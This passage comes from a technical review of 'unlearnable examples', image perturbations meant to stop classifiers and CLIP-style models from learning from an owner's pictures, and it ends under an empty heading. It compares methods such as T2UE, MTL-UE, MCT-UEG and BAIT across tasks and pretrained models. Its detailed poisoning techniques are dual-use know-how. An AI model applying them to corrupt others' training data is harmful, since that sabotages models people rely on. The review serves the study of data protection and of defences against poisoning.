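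T2UE's much larger lead over Unlearnable Clusters on the CIFAR datasets is also inconclusive, because T2UE's texts contained the class names, while Unlearnable Clusters used no labels.

*Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) combines noise in the pictures with trigger words in the captions. When Ma and colleagues removed the trigger words, the noise had almost no effect. New CLIP models trained on Flickr30k still ranked a correct caption in the top ten for about 47% of pictures, compared with 49.3% after clean training and 18.2% with T2UE. But these models were trained on captions, which an ordinary classifier never sees.

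### Whether more misalignment does more harm

If the shortcut account is right, misalignment and harm have no simple relation. Suppose that each target text always produces the same recognisable pattern. In the earlier dataset, which has equal numbers of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, a pattern must carry two bits of information to identify the label.

| Direction of the perturbation | Effect on misalignment in CLIP | Bits carried about the label |
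|---|---|---|
| Every picture towards "spreadsheet" | Increases | 0 |
| Each picture towards one of the other three concepts, at random | Increases | About 0.4 |
| Each concept towards a different wrong concept, always the same one | Increases | 2 |
| Each concept towards its own text | Decreases | 2 |

The second row is nonzero because a picture pushed towards "cat" is never a picture of a cat. T2UE resembles the last row. If it is as harmful as the CIFAR results suggest, availability poisoning doesn't require misalignment between a picture and its text. One for All probably partly resembles the third row, but only if pictures of the same concept tend to have the same opposite text.

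Misalignment could still have an additional effect in the third row. With Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, the network also learned false associations from the wrong features, and its accuracy fell below chance. One for All shows no clear sign of this. All 30 of its results with the 20 new labels are above 5%, which would be chance if the classes were equally large. But they may not have been, and below-chance accuracy is hard to detect when chance is so low.

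There is little direct evidence on whether more misalignment does more harm. Chen and colleagues varied the number of similar concepts and measured how far the pictures moved from those concepts, but they didn't train a classifier on each version. It is therefore unknown whether the version with the most misalignment was also the most harmful.

Ma and colleagues came closer to a dose-response test, though with alignment instead of misalignment. They saved T2UE's generator at different points in its training and made noise with each copy. Noise from copies trained for longer did more harm, and in the 500-pass version most of the increase came within the first 120 passes. The generator was learning to pull pictures towards their own texts, so harm grew as it got better at reducing misalignment. Longer training could also have made the noise patterns easier to tell apart, which would explain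 the result without alignment.

Which wrong concept an attack uses seems to matter more than how far it is from the correct one. *MP-Nav* achieved stronger attacks with similar concepts, which require a smaller shift in meaning than unrelated ones. For pretrained classifiers, *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that each stage of its method for choosing the wrong label made the poison more effective. *One for All*, by contrast, always targets the least similar text. Nobody has compared that choice with a nearby wrong concept using the same generator, and the attacks in *MP-Nav* differ too much from label-agnostic poisoning to show which would work better.

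The breadth of the concept could also matter. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that perturbations made against broad classes, such as "animal", often also work against the narrower classes inside them. That makes sense for attacks on a trained model, because a picture that no longer looks like an animal will not look like a dog either. But poisoning that relies on shortcuts favours narrow concepts, so a poisoner who picks the texts that best fool CLIP could end up with patterns too coarse for the trainer's labels.

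Misalignment would have a more direct effect if the company used CLIP to label the pictures, because One for All could then change the labels themselves. A horse might enter the training set as a "spreadsheet". However, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy when they relabelled their poisoned pictures in much the same way. If One for All's perturbations contain features that other networks can also use, a company that labels with CLIP could end up with a better classifier than one that pays people to label the pictures correctly.

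## Experiments on transfer to other datasets, training methods and tasks

Besides relabeling the photographer's pictures, a company could train on them without any labels, or train a network to trace each animal's outline instead of naming its breed. The photographer might also want to reuse this year's perturbations on next year's pictures. Researchers call perturbations "transferable" if they still work after any one of these changes, so two papers can both report transfer after testing different things.

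### What "transfer" covers

Ren, Xu and colleagues tested transfer to other training methods and images in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022). In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (2025), Li, Cai and colleagues varied the model architecture and the images, including their classes, style and resolution. Yu, Xia and colleagues made perturbations for up to 40 labels per image in *MTL-UE* (2025). In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025), Qu, Xiang and colleagues tested tasks that were not used to make the perturbations. They built on *UnSeg* (Sun and colleagues, 2024), which targets segmentation. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) includes a narrower test on new images from the same dataset.

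| Kind of transfer | What changes | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The same images get different classes | *Unlearnable Clusters*; Chen and colleagues |
| New images | The poisoner reuses patterns, or a trained generator, on other pictures | Ren and colleagues; *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*; Li, Cai and colleagues; Qu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| New architecture | The trainer's network differs from the surrogate | *Unlearnable Clusters*; Li, Cai and colleagues; Yu, Xia and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
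| Another training method | The trainer learns without labels | Ren and colleagues |
| Another task | The trainer wants outlines, boxes or depths instead of a class | Qu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Yu, Xia and colleagues, for tasks known in advance |

The term "cross-task" is especially confusing because Li, Cai and colleagues use it to mean new images with new classes, while the trainer is still classifying pictures. Going from classification to segmentation is a larger step, and none of their five test scenarios includes it. Tests of BAIT, a poisoning method aimed at pretrained models, did include segmentation.

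### Training without labels

In contrastive training on images alone, a network learns to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of each picture. In SimCLR, the most common version, it also learns to give different pictures different features. The trainer then fits a linear classifier to those features, which is the only step that needs labels.

Ren and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised training on the same perturbed images. The perturbations included Contrastive Poisoning, which is designed for training without labels, and Yu and colleagues' random mosaics. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and all figures are accuracies on clean test images.

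| Perturbations | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-100, supervised | CIFAR-100, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% | 74.49% | 63.68% |
| Error-minimising | 14.74% | 89.79% | 5.23% | 62.00% |
| Mosaics | 19.23% | 88.93% | 2.13% | 62.31% |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 92.86% | 47.78% | 72.17% | 16.68% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 10.67% | 52.38% | 0.76% | 19.51% |

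Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 79 points in supervised training but by only a quarter of a point in contrastive training. The shortcut account explains this well. In contrastive training, the network has to recognise a picture's altered copy among copies of other pictures. A pattern shared by all dog pictures doesn't help distinguish one from another, so the network has to use features of the dogs themselves. Contrastive Poisoning, which is made for contrastive training, fails in supervised training because its patterns vary from picture to picture and carry almost no information about the class.

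Ren and colleagues' remedy was to make perturbations that do both jobs. They started with the contrastive loss, which rewards patterns that make a picture's two copies easy to match, and added a term for class separability:

$$\mathcal L_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s perturbations from their mean, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$. The term is small when each class's perturbations form a tight cluster far from the others, which makes them easy for a linear model to separate. As with error-minimising noise, the procedure alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the perturbations.

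The result covers two known training methods but doesn't show transfer to an unknown one, because each contrastive test used the same algorithm that had produced the perturbations. Even then, CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 35.57% with SimSiam to 63.38% with MoCo, so the networks still learned a good deal. The method uses no vision-language model and needs class labels to compute the separability term.

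### Reusing patterns on new images

Ren and colleagues also shuffled perturbations among images. When they gave each image the error-minimising noise made for another image of the same class, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.59% to 21.63% on CIFAR-100. Some of this noise's effect therefore depends on the image it is added to. Shuffling made almost no difference to accuracy with the mosaics or with Ren and colleagues' own perturbations.

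They then applied perturbations made on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A pattern made for aeroplanes can still mark every picture of a "3". Error-minimising noise left accuracy at 27.59%, compared with 11.64% when they made it for the house numbers themselves. The three versions of their own method gave between 9.77% and 11.29%, and the mosaics gave 9.58%.

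But putting the same kind of pattern on every "3" requires the trainer's labels, so these perturbations are not label-agnostic, even though they transfer to new images. The mosaics of random blocks did just as well, so the separability objective has no advantage for supervised training on new images, only for contrastive training.

A generator such as the one in One for All avoids the need to store and assign patterns. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* reports that a generator trained on part of a CIFAR training set also works on the rest. This helps an owner who keeps adding similar pictures, but it is a mild form of transfer because the classes stay the same.

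### A generator for new classes

The Versatile Transferable Generator by Li, Cai and colleagues is meant to handle harder changes. They train it on one labelled source dataset and then use it on others:

1. The generator adds a perturbation to a source picture. A penalty applies whenever the largest pixel change exceeds the budget.
2. A surrogate classifies the perturbed picture, and also a version with an altered appearance. A separate component learns to produce these alterations so that the generator meets pictures unlike those in the source dataset. The generator learns to make the correct label easy to predict.
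3. A further loss ties each perturbation to the name of the picture's class.

Li, Cai and colleagues write the third part as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PLC}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{S_{i,y_i}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{S_{i,k}}}$$

where $B$ is the number of pictures in a batch, $K$ the number of classes, and $S_{i,k}$ the score for matching perturbation $i$ with class $k$. This has the same form as the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, with a perturbation in place of the picture. A frozen encoder supplies the vectors for class names such as "airplane". Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *MUGEN*, describe the method as text-guided, but it isn't clear that the encoder comes from a vision-language model. Text may not matter much here anyway. Its job is to give each class a fixed target, and arbitrary vectors might do that equally well.

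Li, Cai and colleagues report accuracy at the level of random guessing in two of their scenarios: the conventional one, where all the images come from the same distribution, and the "cross-task" one, where both the images and the classes are new. They also found that the perturbations kept working across visual styles, architectures and resolutions, including between 32×32 and 224×224 pixels. They also trained the generator on images from 100 ImageNet classes and applied it to several other datasets. This tested the generator on new classes, but on the same kind of task.

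If accuracy really falls to chance after the classes change, little is left for the trainer to learn from, but how the method achieves this is less obvious. According to Li, Cai and colleagues, tying perturbations to class names makes the generator rely less on what a picture shows. On a new dataset, however, the generator has only the picture to work from, so its perturbations can predict the new labels only if it responds to features that correlate with them. To poison house numbers, a generator trained on animals and vehicles would have to give 3s consistently different perturbations from 8s. It might do this by responding to simple shapes and edges instead of concepts. Measuring how well the perturbations alone predict the new labels would help to settle this.

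### Several labels for each image

A poisoner could list the likely tasks and build in a shortcut for each, instead of relying on one pattern to work for unknown tasks. Yu, Xia and colleagues tried this with datasets whose images each have several labels. CelebA, for example, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, so a separate pattern for every combination would require about 1.1 trillion patterns, though the dataset has only 162,770 training images.

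They first tried two ways of combining simpler patterns. One averages the patterns for all the tasks, so with 40 tasks each pattern is reduced to a fortieth of its strength. The other gives each task its own patch of the image, and the patches shrink as tasks are added. Averaging had almost no effect on CelebA. Patches worked better but also weakened as the number of tasks grew.

MTL-UE instead trains a network to combine the information:

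1. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector $z$.
2. For each task $k$, the method looks up a learned vector $e^k_{y^k}$ for the image's class $y^k$ in that task.
3. A decoder turns all these vectors together into one perturbation, which the method clips to 8/255.
4. A surrogate that predicts all the labels evaluates the result, using the loss of an existing poisoning method, such as error-minimising noise.

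Two extra terms shape the learned vectors. One pushes apart the vectors of different classes within a task, and the other keeps vectors from different tasks nearly orthogonal so that the decoder can treat the tasks separately.

The next table compares a joint network, which predicts all labels, with separate networks for each label. The second dataset, UTKFace, has faces labelled by age group, race and gender. The values are average accuracies with ResNet-18.

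| Perturbations | CelebA, joint | CelebA, separate | UTKFace, joint | UTKFace, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 90.35% | 78.97% | 78.92% |
| Mosaics, averaged | 91.07% | 90.35% | 28.16% | 45.91% |
| Mosaics, in patches | 78.12% | 84.80% | 28.58% | 32.43% |
| Error-minimising | 75.66% | 89.91% | 31.74% | 50.88% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 85.24% | 87.00% | 39.29% | 59.36% |
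| MTL-UE with error-minimising loss | 74.38% | 74.26% | 25.84% | 26.32% |
| MTL-UE with class-targeted loss | 59.51% | 68.65% | 19.84% | 25.59% |

Random guessing on UTKFace would average 27% if the classes were equally common, so MTL-UE left almost nothing useful to learn from that dataset. Many CelebA attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so always answering "no" would be right far more than half the time. The 59.51% average on CelebA is therefore probably lower than constant answers would score, which suggests that the network learned some false associations, as it does with Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison.

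The gain was smaller on chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. Yu, Xia and colleagues measured performance with a score on which random guessing gets 0.5. A joint network scored 0.758 after training on clean data, 0.498 with ordinary error-minimising noise and 0.481 with MTL-UE.

Separate networks were usually less affected by the perturbations than joint networks. Yu, Xia and colleagues think this is because a joint network shares features between tasks, so a shortcut for one label can displace content that the others need. Changing the architecture also reduced the damage. Separate vision transformers trained on CelebA scored 83.22% with the class-targeted version, compared with 87.25% after clean training. The version based on error-minimising noise transferred better, lowering their score to 79.03%.

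An ablation on CelebA measured how much the class-targeted version of the method depends on labels. When it omitted the learned class vectors, the joint network's accuracy was 88.08%. When it omitted the image encoder, so that the perturbation depended only on the labels, accuracy was 62.37%, close to the full method's 59.51%.

Another experiment is more informative about unknown tasks. Yu, Xia and colleagues trained a generator for all three UTKFace labels, then removed the information about one label by replacing its class vector with the average over classes. These are the results for separate networks:

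| Labels the perturbations carry | Age | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 60.46% | 84.45% | 91.86% |
| Age, race | 10.25% | 19.64% | 90.95% |
| Age, gender | 10.70% | 82.68% | 46.41% |
| Race, gender | 57.11% | 16.52% | 52.97% |
| All three | 7.26% | 21.84% | 55.61% |

A perturbation that reduced race and gender classifiers to about chance lowered an age classifier's accuracy by only three percentage points. The information argument predicts such a small drop when a pattern carries almost no information about a label. Joint networks lost somewhat more accuracy on the omitted label, with age accuracy falling from 60.32% to 52.64%.

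MTL-UE works on many tasks at once, but the poisoner knows all of them when making the perturbations. It uses no vision-language model. A poisoner without labels could use CLIP's predictions of attributes such as breed, pose and setting in place of the task labels, but Yu, Xia and colleagues did not try this. Liu, Zhao and Liu apply a similar approach to networks of linked items, such as molecules and citation records. They reuse Ren and colleagues' separability objective to disrupt predictions about single items, links and whole networks, again for tasks chosen beforehand.

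### Why pixel-level tasks are harder

In segmentation, depth estimation and other dense tasks, the trainer's network predicts a value for every pixel. Suppose there are 13 equally common pixel classes, and one picture is half dog and half grass. Identifying a pixel's class with no other information takes $\log_2 13\approx3.7$ bits. A pattern spread over the whole picture could mark it as "dog and grass", which would narrow each pixel to two classes but leave 1 bit per pixel unresolved. To lower its loss further, the network has to find the edge of the dog from the picture itself. Regular layouts can help a little, since grass is usually at the bottom.

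Detection has a similar problem, because the network must place a box around each object as well as name it. A full shortcut has to vary within the picture, with one texture inside a dog's outline and another on the grass, for example, so the poisoner needs to know where everything is. Depth is even harder to mark with a fixed set of patterns, because it varies continuously.

To handle this, MTL-UE replaces the class vectors with small networks that turn each label map into features for the decoder. Yu, Xia and colleagues tested it on NYUv2, which has 795 indoor training images labelled for 13 pixel classes, depth, and the direction each surface faces. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, so lower scores are worse for the trainer, as are higher errors. "Ensemble adversarial" is an existing method that uses 15 saved copies of the surrogate.

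| Perturbations | Segmentation overlap | Relative depth error | Mean surface-direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.05 | 0.167 | 23.7° |
| Error-minimising | 26.45 | 0.235 | 30.3° |
| Ensemble adversarial | 11.41 | 0.288 | 37.1° |
| MTL-UE with error-minimising loss | 2.37 | 0.301 | 38.0° |
| MTL-UE with ensemble adversarial loss | 17.76 | 0.285 | 41.8° |

These networks learn several tasks jointly. Yu, Xia and colleagues write that MTL-UE improves every baseline on every task, but with the ensemble adversarial loss it damaged segmentation less than the original method did. Still, the results show that dense tasks can be poisoned very effectively when the poisoner has the label for every pixel. To get those labels, the photographer would have to draw the outlines or take them from another model.

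### Tasks left out of training

UnSeg avoids this by training a generator against interactive segmentation, in which a person clicks on an object or draws a box around it and a model outlines it. Once trained, the generator needs only the image. Qu and colleagues' method, MCT-UEG, keeps this design but changes how the generator learns, to make its perturbations useful beyond the tasks it trains on.

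For a single task, the generator and a surrogate both try to lower the surrogate's loss on perturbed pictures, as with error-minimising noise. At the start of each round of generator training, Qu and colleagues split the available tasks at random into two halves. Let $\phi$ be the generator's parameters, $L_A$ the loss on a task from one half and $L_B$ the loss on a task from the other. Each update then has four steps:

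1. Take a trial step that helps with task A: $\phi'=\phi-\alpha\nabla L_A(\phi)$.
2. Measure the loss on task B after that step, $L_B(\phi')$, and work out how changing the original $\phi$ would lower it.
3. Take a trial step in the opposite direction and measure how much $L_A$ rises. A small rise means that the solution is "flat", which Qu and colleagues expect to help when the pictures change. They also include averages of this signal from earlier steps on other tasks.
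4. Discard the trial steps and update $\phi$ using all of this feedback together.

For a small trial step, the loss in the second step is approximately

$$L_B(\phi')\approx L_B(\phi)-\alpha\,\nabla L_B(\phi)\cdot\nabla L_A(\phi)$$

The last term rewards changes that help with both tasks at once. Training on the two tasks without this term would still lower $L_A$ and $L_B$, but it would not reward such changes.

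Qu and colleagues trained one generator on six variants of interactive segmentation, in which the user supplied points, boxes, masks or a pair of these. They first tested it on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For object detection, the standard precision score fell from 48.7 to 3.9, compared with 6.1 for UnSeg. For instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, it fell from 43.7 to 3.3, compared with 4.0 for UnSeg. The test tasks and images were new to the generator, but its training tasks had also involved finding objects. MCT-UEG lowered the scores only slightly more than UnSeg did.

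Mosaics lowered the instance segmentation score to 10.8, but the detection score was still 38.9. With CUDA, which applies the same random filter to all images of a class, the scores were 9.7 for segmentation and 46.8 for detection. Harm to one dense task is therefore weak evidence of harm to another. The difficulty of dense tasks also depends on the trainer's model and data.

The tests on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor images with labels for many tasks, covered tasks further from those used in training. Qu and colleagues trained a second generator on COCO using semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel), object detection and human pose estimation. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They evaluated inpainting, which fills in missing parts of pictures, with FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones. Higher keypoint errors and FID are worse for the person training the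 model.

| Perturbations | Training tasks | Scene recognition accuracy | Semantic segmentation overlap | Inpainting FID | Keypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.0% | 41.1 | 59.3 | 3.1 |
| Random noise | – | 69.4% | 39.0 | 60.1 | 3.2 |
| Mosaics | – | 69.8% | 39.5 | 60.4 | 3.2 |
| UnSeg | Interactive segmentation | 68.9% | 36.6 | 61.5 | 4.9 |
| MCT-UEG | Interactive segmentation | 45.2% | 21.5 | 80.4 | 16.5 |
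| UnSeg | The three COCO tasks | 61.9% | 9.2 | 62.7 | 5.5 |
| MCT-UEG | The three COCO tasks | 33.0% | 7.5 | 133.2 | 22.5 |

The scene recognition result is the most convincing, because neither generator had trained on that task and it has little in common with outlining objects. MCT-UEG lowered accuracy by 26 points with one generator and 38 with the other, while UnSeg lowered it by 2 and 9. Even with MCT-UEG, the network still recognised a third to nearly half of the scenes, which is far from useless. The generator that produced the lowest segmentation score, 7.5, had trained on semantic segmentation, so that score isn't evidence of transfer to an unseen task. Keypoint detection was not entirely new to this generator either, because it had trained on pose estimation, which also involves locating points.

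The information argument could explain the difference between the two generators. Interactive segmentation trains a model to locate an object without naming it, whereas the COCO tasks also train it to identify the object. A pattern that marks beds helps to predict "bedroom", so it is a partial shortcut for classifying scenes. But the second generator also had different training pictures and surrogates, which could have caused some or all of the improvement.

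Both additions to the training procedure mattered. With the interactive-segmentation generator, scene accuracy was 45.2% with both, 57.0% without the feedback from task B, and 54.0% without the flatness signal. Replacing the second step with ordinary training on task B gave 56.1%, so nearly all of that step's benefit came from rewarding agreement between tasks. This effect is surprisingly large because $\alpha$ was only 0.0001, which makes the agreement term small unless the gradients are large. The full procedure took 32.1 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 10% longer than UnSeg.

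Qu and colleagues also used the first generator to poison an image-generation model trained on CIFAR-10. The model's FID rose from 3.17 to 58.61, compared with 4.21 when UnSeg was used. This rise is harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy, because a model that learned the perturbed images faithfully would reproduce the perturbations, and that alone would make its output differ from clean images. Measuring the FID of the perturbed training images would show how much of the rise this explains. The same caution applies to the inpainting results.

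MCT-UEG gives the best results on unseen tasks and uses no text or vision-language model, so those results don't depend on text-image misalignment. One of its generators uses segmentation networks as surrogates, and the other uses YOLO 11, a family of fast vision models. The photographer could run either generator on her pictures without labels, outlines or descriptions. Qu and colleagues cite One for All and the Versatile Transferable Generator but don't compare MCT-UEG with either, so it remains unclear whether text guidance would do better or worse on segmentation and detection.

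## Experiments with trainers who use pretrained models

A company with a few thousand pet pictures has little reason to train a network from random weights. It can download one already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on the pet pictures, which is called fine-tuning. Such a network already detects fur and ears, so it may learn the labels from those features and rely little on the photographer's patterns.

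The company could also leave the downloaded network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its outputs, or have a vision-language model write the labels.

### Fine-tuning every layer

*When Priors Backfire* reports the most direct test. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The pretrained networks started from ImageNet weights, and training updated all their layers.

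| Perturbations | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
| Mosaics | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% | 41.15% |
| Game-theoretic generator | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% | 39.68% |
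| One for All | 41.34% | 65.70% | 33.67% | 81.47% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

Pretraining weakened every method on CIFAR-10, and error-minimising noise did almost no harm to pretrained models on CIFAR-100. The from-scratch figures for error-minimising noise, mosaics and Ren and colleagues' method are identical to those in the original papers, so the first two columns probably come from different training recipes. The fine-tuning recipe wasn't strong, since it reached 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than a ResNet-18 usually gets from scratch.

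One for All, which needs no labels, did more damage on CIFAR-100 than any other existing method in the table. It also did the most damage of the existing methods on two of the three other networks tested on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it lowered the trainer's accuracy by less than ten points, perhaps because CLIP treats most of those pictures as showing the same thing.

The researchers looked for the cause in two ways. First, they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy after poisoning fell steadily. Second, they measured how far the parameters moved during training. With error-minimising noise, the parameters of a network trained from scratch hardly moved, while those of a pretrained network moved about as much as they did on clean data. The pretrained network's test accuracy also rose along with its training accuracy, so it was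 learning the content. A shortcut works because it is easier to learn than the content, and pretraining removes much of that advantage.

A poisoner might respond by using a pretrained surrogate, but this helped surprisingly little. Error-minimising noise made that way still left 59.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pretrained surrogate helped more with the version designed to withstand adversarial training, reducing accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08%.

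### How BAIT overrides the content

The researchers' remedy is BAIT ("Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets"). Suppose the photographer has one pattern for dogs and one for cats. With error-minimising noise, the dog pattern goes on dogs and only has to help a network label them "dog", which a pretrained network can do without the pattern. BAIT puts the dog pattern on cats and adjusts it until the network calls them dogs, so the pattern has to outweigh what the picture shows.

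Let $x^i$ be an image of class $i$, $y^i$ its label and $\delta^i$ the pattern for that class. The problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E\,\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j\big),\ j\neq i\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta \mathbb E\,\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i\big)$$

An exact solution is out of reach, so each round approximates it:

1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and train the copy for one step on images that carry their own class's pattern and their correct label.
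2. Put another class's pattern on each image, and adjust that pattern so that the copy predicts the other class.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on images with the updated patterns and correct labels.

A generator produces a perturbation for each image, and the average of these perturbations over a class becomes that class's pattern. During training, the wrong class in the second step changes from the one the surrogate rates most likely to a random one, and finally to the least likely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with all three. Each stage also adds training time, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

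The poisoner uses the wrong labels only while making the patterns. In the released data, pictures of dogs carry the dog pattern and the trainer labels them "dog". BAIT therefore differs from Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, which pushes pictures of dogs towards "cat". BAIT's success is further evidence that a poison can work without pushing pictures towards a wrong concept.

BAIT remained effective when the trainer's pretrained weights differed from the surrogate's. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 20.58% with a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 9.75% with one pretrained on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, a surrogate with random initial weights was nearly as effective as a pretrained one, with accuracy at 22.83% instead of 20.77%. The cross-class objective seems to matter more than the surrogate's pretraining.

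Three common augmentation methods did little to help the trainer. The most effective, Mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 21.08%. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 27.48% at quality 20 and to 68.08% at quality 10, close to the 73.95% that clean images gave after the same quality-10 compression. The researchers object that such strong compression visibly damages the images, but a trainer who cares only about accuracy might accept that.

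A small clean dataset also undid most of the harm. With 90% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, a pretrained network reached 71.88% accuracy, compared with 67.57% when it trained on the clean tenth alone. The perturbed images added about four points, while images with error-minimising noise added almost ten. BAIT therefore comes close to making an owner's pictures useless to a trainer, but it helps an attacker very little, because accuracy never fell more than about half a point below the clean-only figure.

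### A small segmentation test

The researchers also applied perturbations made for CIFAR-10 classification to Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photos with outlined objects. They report the overlap between predicted and true regions for five classes:

| Class | No perturbations | BAIT | Mosaics | UnSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 80.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 30.5 |
| Bicycle | 35.6 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 16.4 |
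| Bird | 84.4 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| Boat | 65.8 | 44.6 | 46.9 | 19.1 |
| Bottle | 74.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 40.4 |

BAIT lowered four of the five scores, by 21 to 41 points. The bicycle score rose by more than 13 points, which a harmful perturbation should not cause, so the clean and perturbed figures may not be fully comparable. BAIT beat the mosaics by less than four points on every class, so binding patterns to wrong labels seems to add little once the task changes to segmentation. UnSeg did more harm than BAIT on all five classes.

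### Wrong targets without known labels

BAIT uses labels to decide which pictures share a pattern and which class counts as wrong. The photographer could replace the labels with groups that CLIP finds, and train each group's pattern to override the content of pictures from other groups. The method doesn't require those groups to match the company's labels exactly.

But a target that is wrong for her groups may still match the company's label. Suppose she has 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds, and the company labels only "dog" and "cat". If she adds the pattern of another breed, chosen at random, to a beagle image, that breed is also a dog two-thirds of the time (24 of 36). Those steps train the pattern to override "beagle" but not "dog". BAIT's last stage, which picks the least plausible class, would usually choose a cat breed, so it might be the most useful stage here. BAIT would also do little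 against labels that breed patterns barely predict, such as indoors and outdoors.

The closest existing test used perturbations optimised on CIFAR-10 to poison Flowers102 and 100 classes of ImageNet. Pretrained networks reached 24.91% and 24.22% accuracy, compared with 44.36% and 51.98% under error-minimising noise. Random guessing would give about 1%, and the paper reports no clean accuracy for either dataset. If the patterns were again averages over classes, making them required the new datasets' labels, and the result is evidence of transfer to new images but not to unknown labels. A fairer test would give BAIT only CLIP's groups and compare it with One for All on the same pretrained networks.

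### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also freeze some of the pretrained layers, leaving their weights unchanged during fine-tuning. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested which layers matter. ResNet-18 has four main blocks, and these are its accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Perturbations | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
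|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks protected the trainer much more than freezing the late ones. *When Priors Backfire* reports the same pattern. For several methods, freezing the first or second block raised accuracy, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it.

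Wang, Ni and colleagues explain this as filtering. If $\Phi(x)$ is a layer's output for image $x$, then

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

measures how much of the perturbation gets through. In networks trained from scratch on poisoned images, this ratio grew from layer to layer. With frozen early layers it stayed small, and the early features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Natural images consist mostly of broad, gradual changes in brightness, while the perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail. Early layers trained on natural images respond weakly to that detail, so little of the shortcut reaches the layers that are still learning.

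To test the explanation, they pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which pushes those layers to keep information about the label. As they increased the weight of these classifiers, accuracy on error-minimising images rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. This fits the filtering account, although better early features could also help a network learn from the images directly. Yu and colleagues' mosaics would be a useful further test because their coarse blocks contain less fine detail.

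Tailoring perturbations to particular pretrained weights helps a poisoner only if the trainer uses those weights. Perturbations tailored to one set of ImageNet weights held accuracy to 28% when the trainer used the same set, but accuracy was 45% or more when the trainer used a different one.

Their alternative is Shallow Semantic Camouflage. It adds a penalty to the training of the surrogate:

$$\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{Gram}(g_\theta(x+\delta))-\mathrm{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|^2$$

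$g_\theta$ denotes the surrogate's early layers, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ denotes the early layers of a frozen reference network. A Gram matrix records which features tend to be active together, which roughly summarizes texture. The penalty keeps the surrogate's early response to perturbed images close to the reference network's response to clean ones. The perturbation then has to lower the classification loss through early layers that behave like pretrained ones.

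When networks started from ImageNet weights with their early layers frozen, camouflage reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%. The best of seven existing methods reduced it to 46.88%, Li, Cai and colleagues' Versatile Transferable Generator to 63.51%, and error-minimising noise to 65.19%. On CIFAR-100, camouflage reduced accuracy to 24.39% and the best existing method to 40.66%. The pretrained networks still learned a good deal from the camouflaged data. When trained on it from scratch, the networks reached only 12.34% on CIFAR-10 and 5.58% on CIFAR-100.

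Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. With the first block frozen, autoregressive noise left 33.61% accuracy in the layer-freezing test but 64.05% in the main comparison. The main comparison also froze the small layer before that block, which may or may not explain the 30-point gap. The comparison leaves out BAIT, so it is unclear which of the two methods does better against frozen early layers. Camouflage also needs the labels, because the classification loss contains $y$.

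### Fixed features and learned prompts

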